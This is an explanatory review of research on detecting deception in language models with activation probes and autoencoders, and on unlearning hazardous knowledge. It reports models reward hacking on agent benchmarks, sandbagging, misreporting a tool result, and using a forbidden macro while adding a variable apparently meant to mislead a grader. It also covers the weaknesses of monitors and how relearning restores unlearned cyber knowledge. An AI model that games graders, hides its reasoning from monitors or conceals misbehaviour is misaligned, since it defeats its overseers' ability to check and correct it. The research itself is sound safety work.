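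Suppose four directions each carry a noisy signal of deception, with independent noise that follows a bell curve. In each direction, the averages for honest and deceptive answers lie one standard deviation apart. If half the answers are deceptive, the best threshold on a single direction classifies 69 per cent of answers correctly. Averaging the signals from all four cuts the noise in half and raises accuracy to 84 per cent. The same redundancy makes the signal harder to remove, because projecting out three of the directions still leaves one that a new probe can read with 69 per cent accuracy.

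The trace a monitor reads doesn't have to cause the deception. It can be a by-product of lying, as long as it also accompanies lies in new situations. In Luikham's experiments, the reply was the better place to detect deception, even though it was the worse place to find a direction for steering.

A word that covers several concepts, such as "deception", causes problems for monitoring as well as removal. If a model represents fabrication and omission differently, a probe trained on fabrications can miss omissions.

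### Building and scoring a deception probe

Most recent deception probes follow a method from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, built on it as follows:

1. Take a simple statement of fact, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
2. Insert it twice as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
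3. Record the residual stream at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five. This cuts the statement off before it becomes clear whether it is true.
4. Train a linear classifier to tell which of the two instructions the model received.

The training data contain no example of a model deceiving anyone for its own ends. The probe therefore needs to be tested in scenarios that give the model a reason to deceive, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging).

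The usual score is the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), the probability that the probe ranks a random deceptive response above a random honest one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and below 0.5 means the ranking tends to be backwards. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUCs above 0.96 on insider trading and sandbagging.

A probe with a high AUC can still make a poor monitor, because a monitor needs a threshold for raising an alarm and honest responses vastly outnumber deceptive ones. Suppose 1 response in 1,000 is deceptive, and the developer sets the threshold so that 1 per cent of honest responses trigger an alarm. If the scores of honest and deceptive responses form two bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUC of 0.96 catches 56 per cent of the deceptive responses at that threshold. Among 100,000 responses, it raises 56 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

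The false alarms also follow a pattern. Parrack and colleagues found that instruction-pair probes often flag fiction and role-play. Levy found that classifiers built from similar pairs mostly distinguished recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. A monitor with this weakness would work well on a test set of factual questions but often raise false alarms for a user who writes novels.

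### One probe or several

To test how much choosing better training examples could help, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens used. The pair of instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in the probes' scores, compared with 2.7 per cent for the layer, 2.5 per cent for the facts and 0.6 per cent for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the pair of instructions explained 71.0 per cent.

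They take this as evidence that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than any particular content. But the result may instead arise because the two classes differ only in the instruction, so changing the instruction changes what the probe learns to detect. A probe could do well in training by detecting that the model is playing an untrustworthy character, which would also explain the false alarms on fiction.

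The researchers then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception from an existing taxonomy, including bluffing, concealment, evasion and white lies, and other instructions that varied the general wording. They tested the probes on ten datasets of Gemma's own responses. The table shows AUCs for five of the datasets and the average for all ten. MASK is a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise report as true.

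| Dataset | Default instructions | Best of the 16 deception types |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game (the model is told to lie) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The single probe that did best on a separate validation set had an average AUC of 0.721, compared with 0.689 for the default, a gain of 0.032. Choosing the best type of deception for each dataset gained 0.108, bringing the average to 0.797. Even the larger gain is modest in practice. Under the same bell-curve assumption and at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it raises the share of deceptive responses caught from about 5 to about 12 per cent.

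The gain of 0.108 is also an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset by its score on the test data. Even sixteen equally good probes would score differently by chance, so the best would always seem to be an improvement. To check, they picked the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent by chance, so the differences are mostly real.

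Knowing the type of deception in advance helped less consistently. On artificial datasets made for each of the 16 types, the matching probe ranked among the top three in 8 cases, where chance would give 3, and beat the default probe in 12. Some probes also gave similar scores. Those for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85 with one another. The 16 words for deception therefore seem to correspond to fewer than 16 directions, but more than one.

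The default probe flagged one truthful answer as deceptive. The prompt told the model that it was a spokesperson for Boeing, and an airline executive asked whether the company had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The probe for overt lies classed the model's answer as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may flag answers that go against the model's assigned role, whether or not they are true.

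Probes trained on part of each test dataset reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so something in Gemma's activations separates honest from deceptive responses almost perfectly in each. The hard part is finding a direction in one dataset that still works in another. (A probe trained this way can use any difference between the two classes, including incidental ones, so its score doesn't prove that the trace is deception.)

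### Lie types and the shape of the probe

A more flexible classifier might find what a linear probe misses. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared several kinds on Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters. They took training examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested the probes on four parts of the benchmark Liars' Bench:

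- in Convincing Game, the prompt tells the model to convince the user of something false about itself, for instance that it is human;
- in Gender Secret, fine-tuning has taught the model the user's gender and to keep it secret, and the lie is to deny knowing it;
- in Harm-Pressure Choice, the model gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in a harmful context, such as building a bioweapon, although it answers correctly elsewhere;
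- in Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report, the model denies knowing how to do something dangerous that it does know.

The first two probes in the table read a single direction. The third projects activations onto two directions, one for truth and one for whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, because earlier lie detectors had confused falsehood with the word "not". The fourth adds products of coordinates, with the score

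f(h) = w·h + hᵀWh + b

A quadratic probe of this kind could in principle detect the product of two coordinates that remained after erasure in the four-coordinate example at the beginning. Each cell gives the AUC at one-fifth and two-thirds of the model's depth for probes trained on fabrications.

| Test | Logistic regression | Difference of means | Two-dimensional subspace | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
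| Convincing Game | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.62 / 0.44 | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.66 / 0.67 |
| Gender Secret | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.44 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.61 | 0.47 / 0.38 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.62 / 0.31 | 0.64 / 0.32 | 0.52 / 0.38 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.14 / 0.19 | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.12 |

Making the probes more flexible hardly helped. The subspace probe did somewhat better than logistic regression on Gender Secret at the greater depth and about as well elsewhere. The quadratic probe scored highest in three of the eight comparisons, but every probe scored below 0.5 in those three. In a separate comparison on Gemma 2 27B, probes on sparse autoencoder features scored about the same as probes on the raw activations, or slightly worse.

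The scores of 0.12 to 0.19 in the last row are further from chance than most of the others. Reversing the logistic probe's answers would turn 0.13 into 0.87, but would also turn its 0.84 on Convincing Game into 0.16. A developer would therefore need to know in advance which kind of lie to expect before deciding whether to reverse the probe. At the default threshold, the deeper logistic probe caught 99 per cent of the lies in Convincing Game and almost none of the false denials of knowledge.

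Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials under safety pressure in opposite ways. But the probe may have learned something other than deception. For example, if the fabrications in the training data are more assertive than the honest answers, the probe could have learned to detect assertiveness. In the last test, the lie is "I don't know" and the honest answer is a confident yes, so such a probe would rank the answers backwards even if the model represented both kinds of lie in the same way. The researchers accept that the difference between the artificial training data and the test prompts probably contributes to the result.

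Changing the type of lie used in training changed the scores, but no type was best on every test. At the shallower depth, training on exaggerations worked best for Convincing Game, fabrications for Harm-Pressure Choice and omissions for Harm-Pressure Knowledge. For Gender Secret, training without DolusChat worked best. Training on all three types at once never gave the best score at either depth. If the types leave different traces, a single linear boundary has to compromise between them. Moustafa and colleagues did no significance tests, so the small differences between conditions may be noise, but the failures on the last test are too large and consistent to be noise.

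Both teams suggest combining several specialised probes. This would cover more kinds of deception but also raise more false alarms. Ten independent probes, each with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, would together flag 9.6 per cent of honest responses. To keep the total at 1 per cent, each probe would need a rate of about 0.1 per cent and would therefore miss more lies.

### Counting deception directions

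Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues developed for gender, seems to offer a way to measure how widely a model spreads deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) applied it to six Qwen 2.5 models, two of which DeepSeek had trained further for reasoning. They asked each model to argue persuasively for either the right or the wrong answer to a question from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and trained a linear probe on the last token to tell the two kinds of argument apart.

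The probes' accuracy was close to chance in the smallest models, which have 1.5 billion parameters. It was about 80 per cent in the ordinary models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and about 90 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Accuracy was highest about two-thirds of the way through the network. Boxo and colleagues then repeated the projections until accuracy fell to chance, which took about 20 rounds in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in both Qwen 14B and DeepSeek 7B.

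Researchers describe 20 to nearly 100 directions that encode deception. This helps anyone building a monitor, because a probe has many directions to read. It also means that removing the first direction a classifier finds would leave many others for a second classifier to use.

But someone wouldn't have to remove as many directions as the count suggests. By the theorem behind LEACE, removing one direction, the one between the two classes' averages, leaves a linear probe with no advantage in loss, at least on the data used to compute the averages. Nullspace projection takes more rounds because its classifiers usually pick other directions.

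Noise in the training data can inflate the count in the same way. Suppose there is one true direction, and each round's classifier finds a direction that has a cosine of 0.3 with what remains of it. Each projection then leaves 95 per cent of the remaining length, so 62 per cent of the original length is left after 10 rounds and 39 per cent after 20. Removing a single direction could therefore take dozens of projections.

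The difference between 20 and nearly 100 doesn't show that larger models spread deception more widely either. Qwen 3B's probe started with lower accuracy, so there was less signal to remove before its accuracy fell to chance. The larger models also have more dimensions in which a new classifier can find leftover signal.

Boxo and colleagues did not test how the projections affect what the models write, so the count is not evidence about causes. The arguments cover subjects from nutrition to international law, so some directions may represent signs of a wrong answer in just one subject. The researchers also acknowledge that arguing for a wrong option on request may not be true deception.

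Moustafa and colleagues used the same procedure and found that it lowered logistic probes' scores only slightly, for example from 0.84 to 0.82 on Convincing Game. They infer that the deception signal is partly distributed. Their inference fits the earlier counts, but the same objection applies, because inaccurate projections can cause a slow decline just as many carriers can.

### Reward hacking as an easier target

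Some forms of misbehaviour, such as reward hacking, may be easier to detect than deception in general. Reward hacking means getting a good score on a task without doing what the task was for, for instance by copying the answer key or exploiting a bug in the grader. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) did this in 50 to 96 per cent of their attempts at three common benchmarks for AI agents. These figures include attempts in which a model copied a memorised solution despite instructions to solve the problem independently.

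Goodfire's researchers computed a reward-hacking direction as the difference between average activations on simple, artificial coding examples. They report that the resulting probes generalized well beyond their training data and caught cases that a language model reading the agent's chain of thought had missed.

Two features of reward hacking probably make it easier to monitor than deception. It is a narrower concept, since it always involves a task and a way of scoring it. It is also common in these settings, so false alarms are less of a problem. If half of all attempts involve reward hacking, and a probe catches 56 per cent of those with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, 98 per cent of its alarms are correct. With the same rates and 1 deceptive response in 1,000, only about 5 per cent of alarms would be correct.

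To find out what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One describes computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests instead of in ordinary use. Another describes a program that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. These examples show that the direction concerns cheating and gaming a measure, not just a quirk of code. They also show that it responds to texts *about* cheating, as sparse autoencoder features named "deception" may respond to stories about con artists. An agent that reads a bug report about a flawed test, or warns its user about one, might therefore trigger the monitor without having cheated.

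### Turning activations into text

Every probe so far begins with a concept that someone has named and labelled. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used no such labels. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it passes each activation through a written description instead of a list of feature strengths. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation h and writes a text z, and the second reads only z and tries to rebuild h. Training minimises

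‖h − rebuild(z)‖²

so the first copy learns to write descriptions that help the second. For the Claude models tested, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the originals.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or readable. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, because some early runs without this step produced garbled text. The finished descriptions still contain many false details. For a rhyme about a carrot, one description quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Claims are more often correct when they concern the general theme or recur over several neighbouring tokens.

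A description can add information to a yes-or-no alarm, as a case from the testing of Claude Opus 4.6 shows. A user asked the model to work out a sum with a tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis of sparse autoencoder features supported this by showing that the model had calculated 491 before it called the tool.

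In another case, a task forbade Claude Mythos Preview from using macros. The model used one anyway and added a variable to indicate that it had not. The descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's written reasoning never mentioned a grader.

Researchers have also used NLAs to look for a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions showed signs of this awareness on 26 per cent of problems from a popular coding benchmark. They also showed signs of it in 16 per cent of tests for destructive actions during coding, although the model never said in those tests that it suspected it was being tested. The figure for ordinary conversations with users was below 1 per cent.

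These percentages depend on how the researchers sampled and graded the responses. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness of being tested if a grading model found such awareness in any of the 50 descriptions. Their instructions had to tell the grader how to distinguish this awareness from a description of an exam question. The method therefore still relies on a concept that people specify, although that concept can be broader and easier to revise than a set of training labels. On a test designed to elicit blackmail, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model stated it outright, because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage.

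Nobody can check the figures against the model's actual state, but they change in the expected direction. Steering the model towards awareness of being tested raised the figures, and steering it away lowered them. More realistic prompts also lowered them or left them unchanged, though several of these differences were within the noise.

An NLA can help most when investigators don't yet know what to look for. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation, then gave the model to an AI auditor. With an NLA, and without access to the training data, the auditor identified the motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools.

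An NLA uses a language model to describe an activation, so it may infer or invent things that the activation doesn't contain. A linear probe can't do this, because it only computes a weighted sum of the activation. But an NLA may be able to read information that the model stores nonlinearly. An NLA also takes far more compute. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A linear probe needs only one multiplication per dimension at each token, so it can run continuously.

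### How far developers rely on monitors

Developers have begun using activation monitors despite these problems, partly because reading a model's text is becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

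OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for internal use that starts with activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People then respond to what the system finds. In a layered system like this, the probes can use a lower threshold because later layers can sort out false alarms. But if the later layers examine only what the probes flag, they can't catch a kind of deception that the probes miss. Developers also have to be careful about training a model against its monitor, since the model may learn to avoid detection instead of learning not to deceive.

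The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood effectiveness and limits. Lindsey, at Anthropic, argues that it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy activation monitors because we may learn less from models' text. Anthropic's researchers try to confirm findings from NLAs with independent methods before fully trusting them.

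## Hazardous knowledge: unlearning after training

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without monitors or filters and train it further, so any protection has to be in the weights. Developers can try to build in this protection through unlearning, which means training the finished model to lose certain knowledge, such as how to attack computer networks.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj et al., 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes three possible results of unlearning. In behavioural suppression, the model keeps the knowledge but stops expressing it under ordinary prompts. In attenuation, training weakens the model's internal representation of the knowledge. In true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one that never saw the data. Suppression may be enough to stop a model reciting copyrighted text, but Shankar and colleagues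 argue that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting. None of the methods they reviewed reliably achieves it.

### WMDP and RMU

Much of the research on hazardous knowledge builds on a 2024 paper by Nathaniel Li and colleagues, which introduced a test and an unlearning method. The test, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It is a proxy because the questions cover knowledge related to weapons and attacks, not instructions for carrying them out. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25 per cent right. Researchers have usually taken a score near that level as a sign that unlearning worked.

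The method is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). It needs one set of texts on the hazardous subject and another on harmless subjects. Before training, the developer picks a random direction u and a length c. Training then minimises two losses on the activations h at a chosen layer:

- on hazardous text, ‖h − c·u‖²
- on other text, ‖h − h₀‖²

where h₀ is the original model's activation on the same text. The first loss pushes every activation on hazardous text towards the same meaningless vector. If it succeeded completely, later layers would receive the same input whatever the question was. The second loss keeps the model's behaviour on other subjects close to the original.

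Neither loss measures knowledge, and a network can satisfy both by learning a switch:

h = (1 − s)·h₀ + s·c·u

Here s is close to 1 when the text concerns the hazardous subject and close to 0 otherwise. The model's knowledge of the subject could remain in its weights, and the switch would only prevent its use.

In 2024, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* found that, on hazardous topics, RMU worked mostly by adding so much junk to the residual stream that the model became incoherent. When the researchers removed the junk, the model regained most of its coherence and a significant part of its hazardous knowledge. It did not regain all of that knowledge, so RMU had apparently done some damage beyond adding the junk.

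### Gradient ascent and NPO

Other methods act on the model's output. Ordinary training raises the probability π(x) that the model gives to a text x. Gradient ascent lowers this probability for the texts to be forgotten by minimising log π(x). Because log π(x) has no lower limit, training keeps lowering it just as strongly after the text has become extremely improbable.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) reduces the push as the text becomes less probable. If π₀(x) is the original model's probability and β is a small positive constant, it minimises

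(2/β) · log(1 + (π(x)/π₀(x))^β)

The slope of this loss with respect to log π(x) is 2r/(1 + r), where r = (π(x)/π₀(x))^β. At the start, r is 1 and the slope is 1, the same as for gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, the slope is 0.54 once log π(x) has fallen by 10, and 0.013 once it has fallen by 50. NPO's updates therefore become very small, while gradient ascent keeps changing weights the model also needs for other things.

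Researchers often compare such methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors, which specifies which authors a model should forget and which it should remember. Using invented people avoids privacy problems, according to *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025). Gradient ascent can do severe damage even when the target is small. When *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (2025) used it to remove 20 question-and-answer pairs about one author, accuracy on the other invented authors fell from 70 to 39 per cent, and accuracy on general knowledge, including real authors, fell from 83 to 22 per cent.

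Shankar and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent sends the model along a new path instead of undoing the training that put the knowledge there, and that it leaves the underlying representations largely intact. A method can therefore badly damage other knowledge and still fail to delete its target.

### Relearning tests

A model that scores 25 per cent on WMDP may have lost the knowledge or may only be failing to use it. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a test that distinguishes the two. They split the facts to be removed into two sets, chosen so that knowing one set would not help anyone infer the other, and used several methods to unlearn both. They then fine-tuned the model on the first set and questioned it about the second. Accuracy on the second set returned to 88 per cent of its original level, which could not have happened if unlearning had deleted those facts.

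That figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing also earns points. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of test on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where Llama-3.1-8B originally scored 57.6 per cent. A return to 88 per cent of that score would be 50.7 per cent. Subtracting the 25 points available from guessing from both scores leaves 25.7 of the original 32.6 points, so 79 per cent of the knowledge would remain, which is still most of it.

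In the same year, Jakub Łucki and colleagues examined unlearning from an attacker's point of view. They also found that models unlearned with RMU kept hazardous abilities, and they questioned whether unlearning has any advantage over ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse. Xiao and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks brought back some of the removed knowledge, so a company that adapted an unlearned model for customer service might accidentally restore some of it.

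### Two ways of hiding an answer

In the second part of their neuron study, from November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined how unlearning had lowered models' scores. They compared each neuron in publicly available unlearned models with the same neuron before unlearning. These models had been trained to forget a collection of cybersecurity texts, then tested on WMDP to see whether the forgetting carried over to questions.

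*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives the study's main figures. In the usual test, a model chooses among the letters A to D, and some unlearned models scored close to 25 per cent on its 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Shone and Dunlap also left out the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. A model with no knowledge left would do so on about a quarter of them, or somewhat more if the wording of the answers gave hints.

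The study found two main ways in which unlearning hid the answers. In the first, text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that disrupts the model's computation. This resembles a backdoor, except that the hidden behaviour is confusion and the trigger is a whole subject. RMU's two losses allow this kind of switch. According to 凤凰网, the methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way. A developer who chose an unlearning method by its WMDP score could therefore choose the one that hides the answers best.

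In the second, the model works out the answer in its middle layers and then suppresses it near the output. Gradient ascent, NPO, its variant SimNPO, and TAR (a method designed to resist tampering) all had this effect. They did it partly by strengthening neurons that were already active on all kinds of text. The activations of these neurons grew by a factor of 3 to 50, and with TAR by up to several hundred. These neurons also respond to harmless text, which may explain part of the damage that gradient ascent does elsewhere, though that link is a guess.

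Two experiments suggest that unlearning hid the answers rather than deleting them. Models made with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, showed a shift in one common direction when they read cybersecurity questions. Removing this shift raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent. In several other models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state was enough to make some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

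These results are stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy after ablation, which a random disturbance could also cause. A random disturbance could not produce the right answers to hundreds of technical questions, so if accuracy rises this much, the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

When the researchers intervened on neurons that help a model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead. By contrast, the 14 unlearned models kept the same preferred answer to most questions.

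Comparing neurons before and after training can reveal other changes that ordinary tests miss. Shone and Dunlap had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 58 fine-tuned models with hidden behaviours, such as a false belief or a secret word. It identified 40 per cent of the behaviours from the models' outputs alone, 61 per cent when it could also steer the models along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and 75 per cent when it could read the neurons as well. The method requires the original model, which a developer checking its own unlearning would have.

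### Facts about people who do not exist

WMDP covers public knowledge, so a person who questions an unlearned model may give away part of the answer. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study also from November 2026, avoids this problem by using TOFU's invented authors. It reports that a model can appear to have forgotten these authors on standard tests, but that changing the questions and using strategic prompts gave different results. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) gives the highest recovery rate as 84.3 per cent.

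In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), which appears to be the full paper, the researchers first taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct all the TOFU facts, then used six methods to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of them. A second language model wrote and refined the prompts, and a third, which had access to the facts, scored the answers for leakage.

The model that wrote the prompts had not been trained on TOFU and could not have learned about the authors anywhere else, so its prompts could not have supplied the answers. Apart from lucky guesses, any correct detail must have come from the unlearned model's own weights. The study is therefore good evidence that unlearning hid the knowledge.

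However, 84.3 per cent is a maximum, and repeated attempts can make recovery look easier than it is. If a single prompt had a 10 per cent chance of drawing out a fact, at least one of 18 independent attempts would succeed 85 per cent of the time. The researchers could recognise a success because their judge knew the facts, but a real user who got several different answers would often not know which to believe.

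*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) reports a similar result, measuring how much of the original answers' wording came back. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.529 before unlearning. After SimNPO had removed the facts, the model scored 0.544 in a conversation designed to bring them up, so by this measure it leaked as much as the original. The test had only 40 questions. Some of the overlap comes from ordinary phrases that any fluent answer would share, but this applies to both models.

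Neither study provides much evidence about hazardous knowledge. The models in them learned about invented authors through brief fine-tuning on a few thousand questions and answers. Language models learn biology and computer security from huge numbers of documents during their original training, and their knowledge of one topic supports their knowledge of others. This could make hazardous knowledge harder to remove than an invented biography. Any facts that leak out could also be harder to use, since a single fact about a pathogen is not enough to make a weapon, whereas an author's birthplace is useful by itself.

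Some hazardous abilities, such as attacking a computer network, are largely skills. The discussion of *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* raises the possibility that models store arbitrary facts and learned skills in different kinds of circuits, so unlearning might work differently on each. Tests on invented authors involve only arbitrary facts, so they may not show how well unlearning removes skills.

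### Why a little training restores so much

In Deeb and Roger's test, training on some facts restored other, unrelated ones. It would explain this result if unlearning mostly adds one switch that blocks every cybersecurity fact, because training on any of those facts would then weaken the switch and restore the rest.

Xiao and colleagues developed a more general account of this. They recorded activations on the texts to be forgotten and computed the principal components of those activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few components accounted for most of the variation. These reflect what many of the texts have in common, while the many minor components reflect what is particular to each text.

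They then measured how far unlearning and relearning moved the activations along each component. Gradient ascent mostly changed the activations along the dominant components. A short relearning run often reversed more than 90 per cent of these changes, but much less of the changes along minor components. Other unlearning losses gave the same pattern.

This happens because each weight update adds up contributions from many examples, and each contribution depends on the example's activations. The contributions reinforce each other along directions that the examples share, but are small and tend to cancel along directions particular to single examples. Unlearning and relearning both work this way, so an attacker's training automatically changes the weights along the same directions as the developer's training did.

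With some simplifying assumptions, Xiao and colleagues derive the fraction of the change along component k that relearning reverses after T steps:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σₖ²·T)

Here σₖ² is the variance along the component and c is a constant. If relearning has reversed 95 per cent of the change along the largest component, c·σ²·T is about 3. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is about 0.03, so relearning has reversed only 3 per cent of the change.

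Their remedy, minor component unlearning, follows directly. Before computing the unlearning loss, it removes the average activation and the dominant components:

P(h) = h − (h·v₀)v₀ − (h·v₁)v₁ − … − (h·vₖ)vₖ

With RMU, for example, training then minimises ‖P(h) − c·u‖² on hazardous text. The dominant components no longer contribute to the loss, so training is less likely to change them.

The table shows results on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. "After relearning" is the accuracy on one-fifth of the facts after fine-tuning on the other four-fifths. MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that pushes the outputs of MLP blocks toward being perpendicular to their original values. CIR is an earlier technique that removes dominant components from each training update instead of from the loss.

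| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU with minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with both | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

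RMU and MLP Breaking both looked successful until relearning restored nearly all the lost accuracy. RMU also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 12 points, and by almost 20 in the corresponding biology experiment. Minor component unlearning did little by itself. Most of the improvement came from CIR, although the combination was clearly best. It kept accuracy after relearning at 31.6 per cent and lowered the MMLU score by less than half a point. On biology, its accuracy after relearning was even lower, at 26.4 per cent, which is close to guessing.

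Xiao and colleagues also report that the gap between the last two stages fell from 17.0 points with CIR alone to 5.7 with both techniques. Half of this improvement is only apparent, because the combination had a higher score before relearning. CIR alone scored 20.2 per cent at that point, which is a little suspicious. A model that knows nothing should get 25 per cent, so one that reliably scores less must be using some knowledge to avoid the right answers. With a small set of questions, the low score could also be chance.

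Two controls support the explanation that the benefit came from leaving out the dominant components in particular. When the researchers instead removed 32 random directions from the loss, accuracy after relearning was 37.6 per cent, about the same as with CIR alone. Removing 32 components from the middle of the order gave 36.9 per cent. Adding the technique also narrowed the gap in models from the Gemma and Qwen families.

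This is the most promising result so far for unlearning hazardous knowledge after training, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge was deleted. The researchers' formula implies that changes along minor components take longer to reverse, but that longer training reverses more of them. They do argue that an attacker's updates along these components would largely cancel out, no matter how long the attacker trained. They left tests against jailbreaks to later work and measured side effects only on MMLU and ordinary text. Neither result shows how well the models answered harmless questions about computer security or virology.

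### Clamping features

Sparse autoencoders offer a more selective way to suppress a subject, at least in principle. The developer looks for features that are active on hazardous text and rarely active elsewhere, then clamps them, fixing their strength at a chosen value. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) contrasts this with RMU, which randomises the representations of a dangerous subject without showing what it has changed. With clamping, the developer can see which features the intervention affects. The conditional version clamps features only when the relevant ones are active, so the model processes other text as before.

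In 2024 experiments with two small Gemma models, setting biology features to zero was ineffective, so the researchers had to set them to negative values instead. Suppressing a single feature this way could stop the model from answering some of the WMDP biology questions, with very little effect on other subjects. Suppressing several features covered more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of RMU. This would be expected if each feature represents part of the subject and is also used for some neighbouring ones.

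Clamping with a negative strength is also more like steering than deletion, because it pushes the model away from the subject and leaves the weights unchanged. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the clamp, so clamping suits a developer that runs the model on its own servers better than one that publishes the weights.

A later method, CRISP, builds the change into the model's weights. It finds features that are much more active on the target subject than on other text, then fine-tunes the model to keep their activation low on that subject. Relearning can reverse this suppression.

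### Editing the embeddings

The robustness of unlearning also depends on which parts of the model are trained. *Mechanistic Unlearning* finds that robustness differs starkly between methods of choosing these parts, and it distinguishes methods that select them mainly for preserving the model's output. Most current methods, including RMU and CRISP, act on the MLP blocks. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* points out that they leave the embeddings, the vectors the model starts with, unchanged. The embedding of "Hogwarts" contains a good deal of information about Harry Potter even before the first layer processes it. If unlearning leaves that information in place, fine-tuning can use it to restore the removed knowledge.

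The paper's method, EMBER, edits the embeddings in three steps:

1. Collect 300 sentences about the target concept and 300 on other subjects, and factorise the embeddings of their tokens. This approximates each embedding as a sum of a few shared features, each of which belongs to a small group of tokens.
2. Keep the features that occur mainly in tokens found only in the sentences about the concept. A language model then checks whether the tokens really fit the concept.
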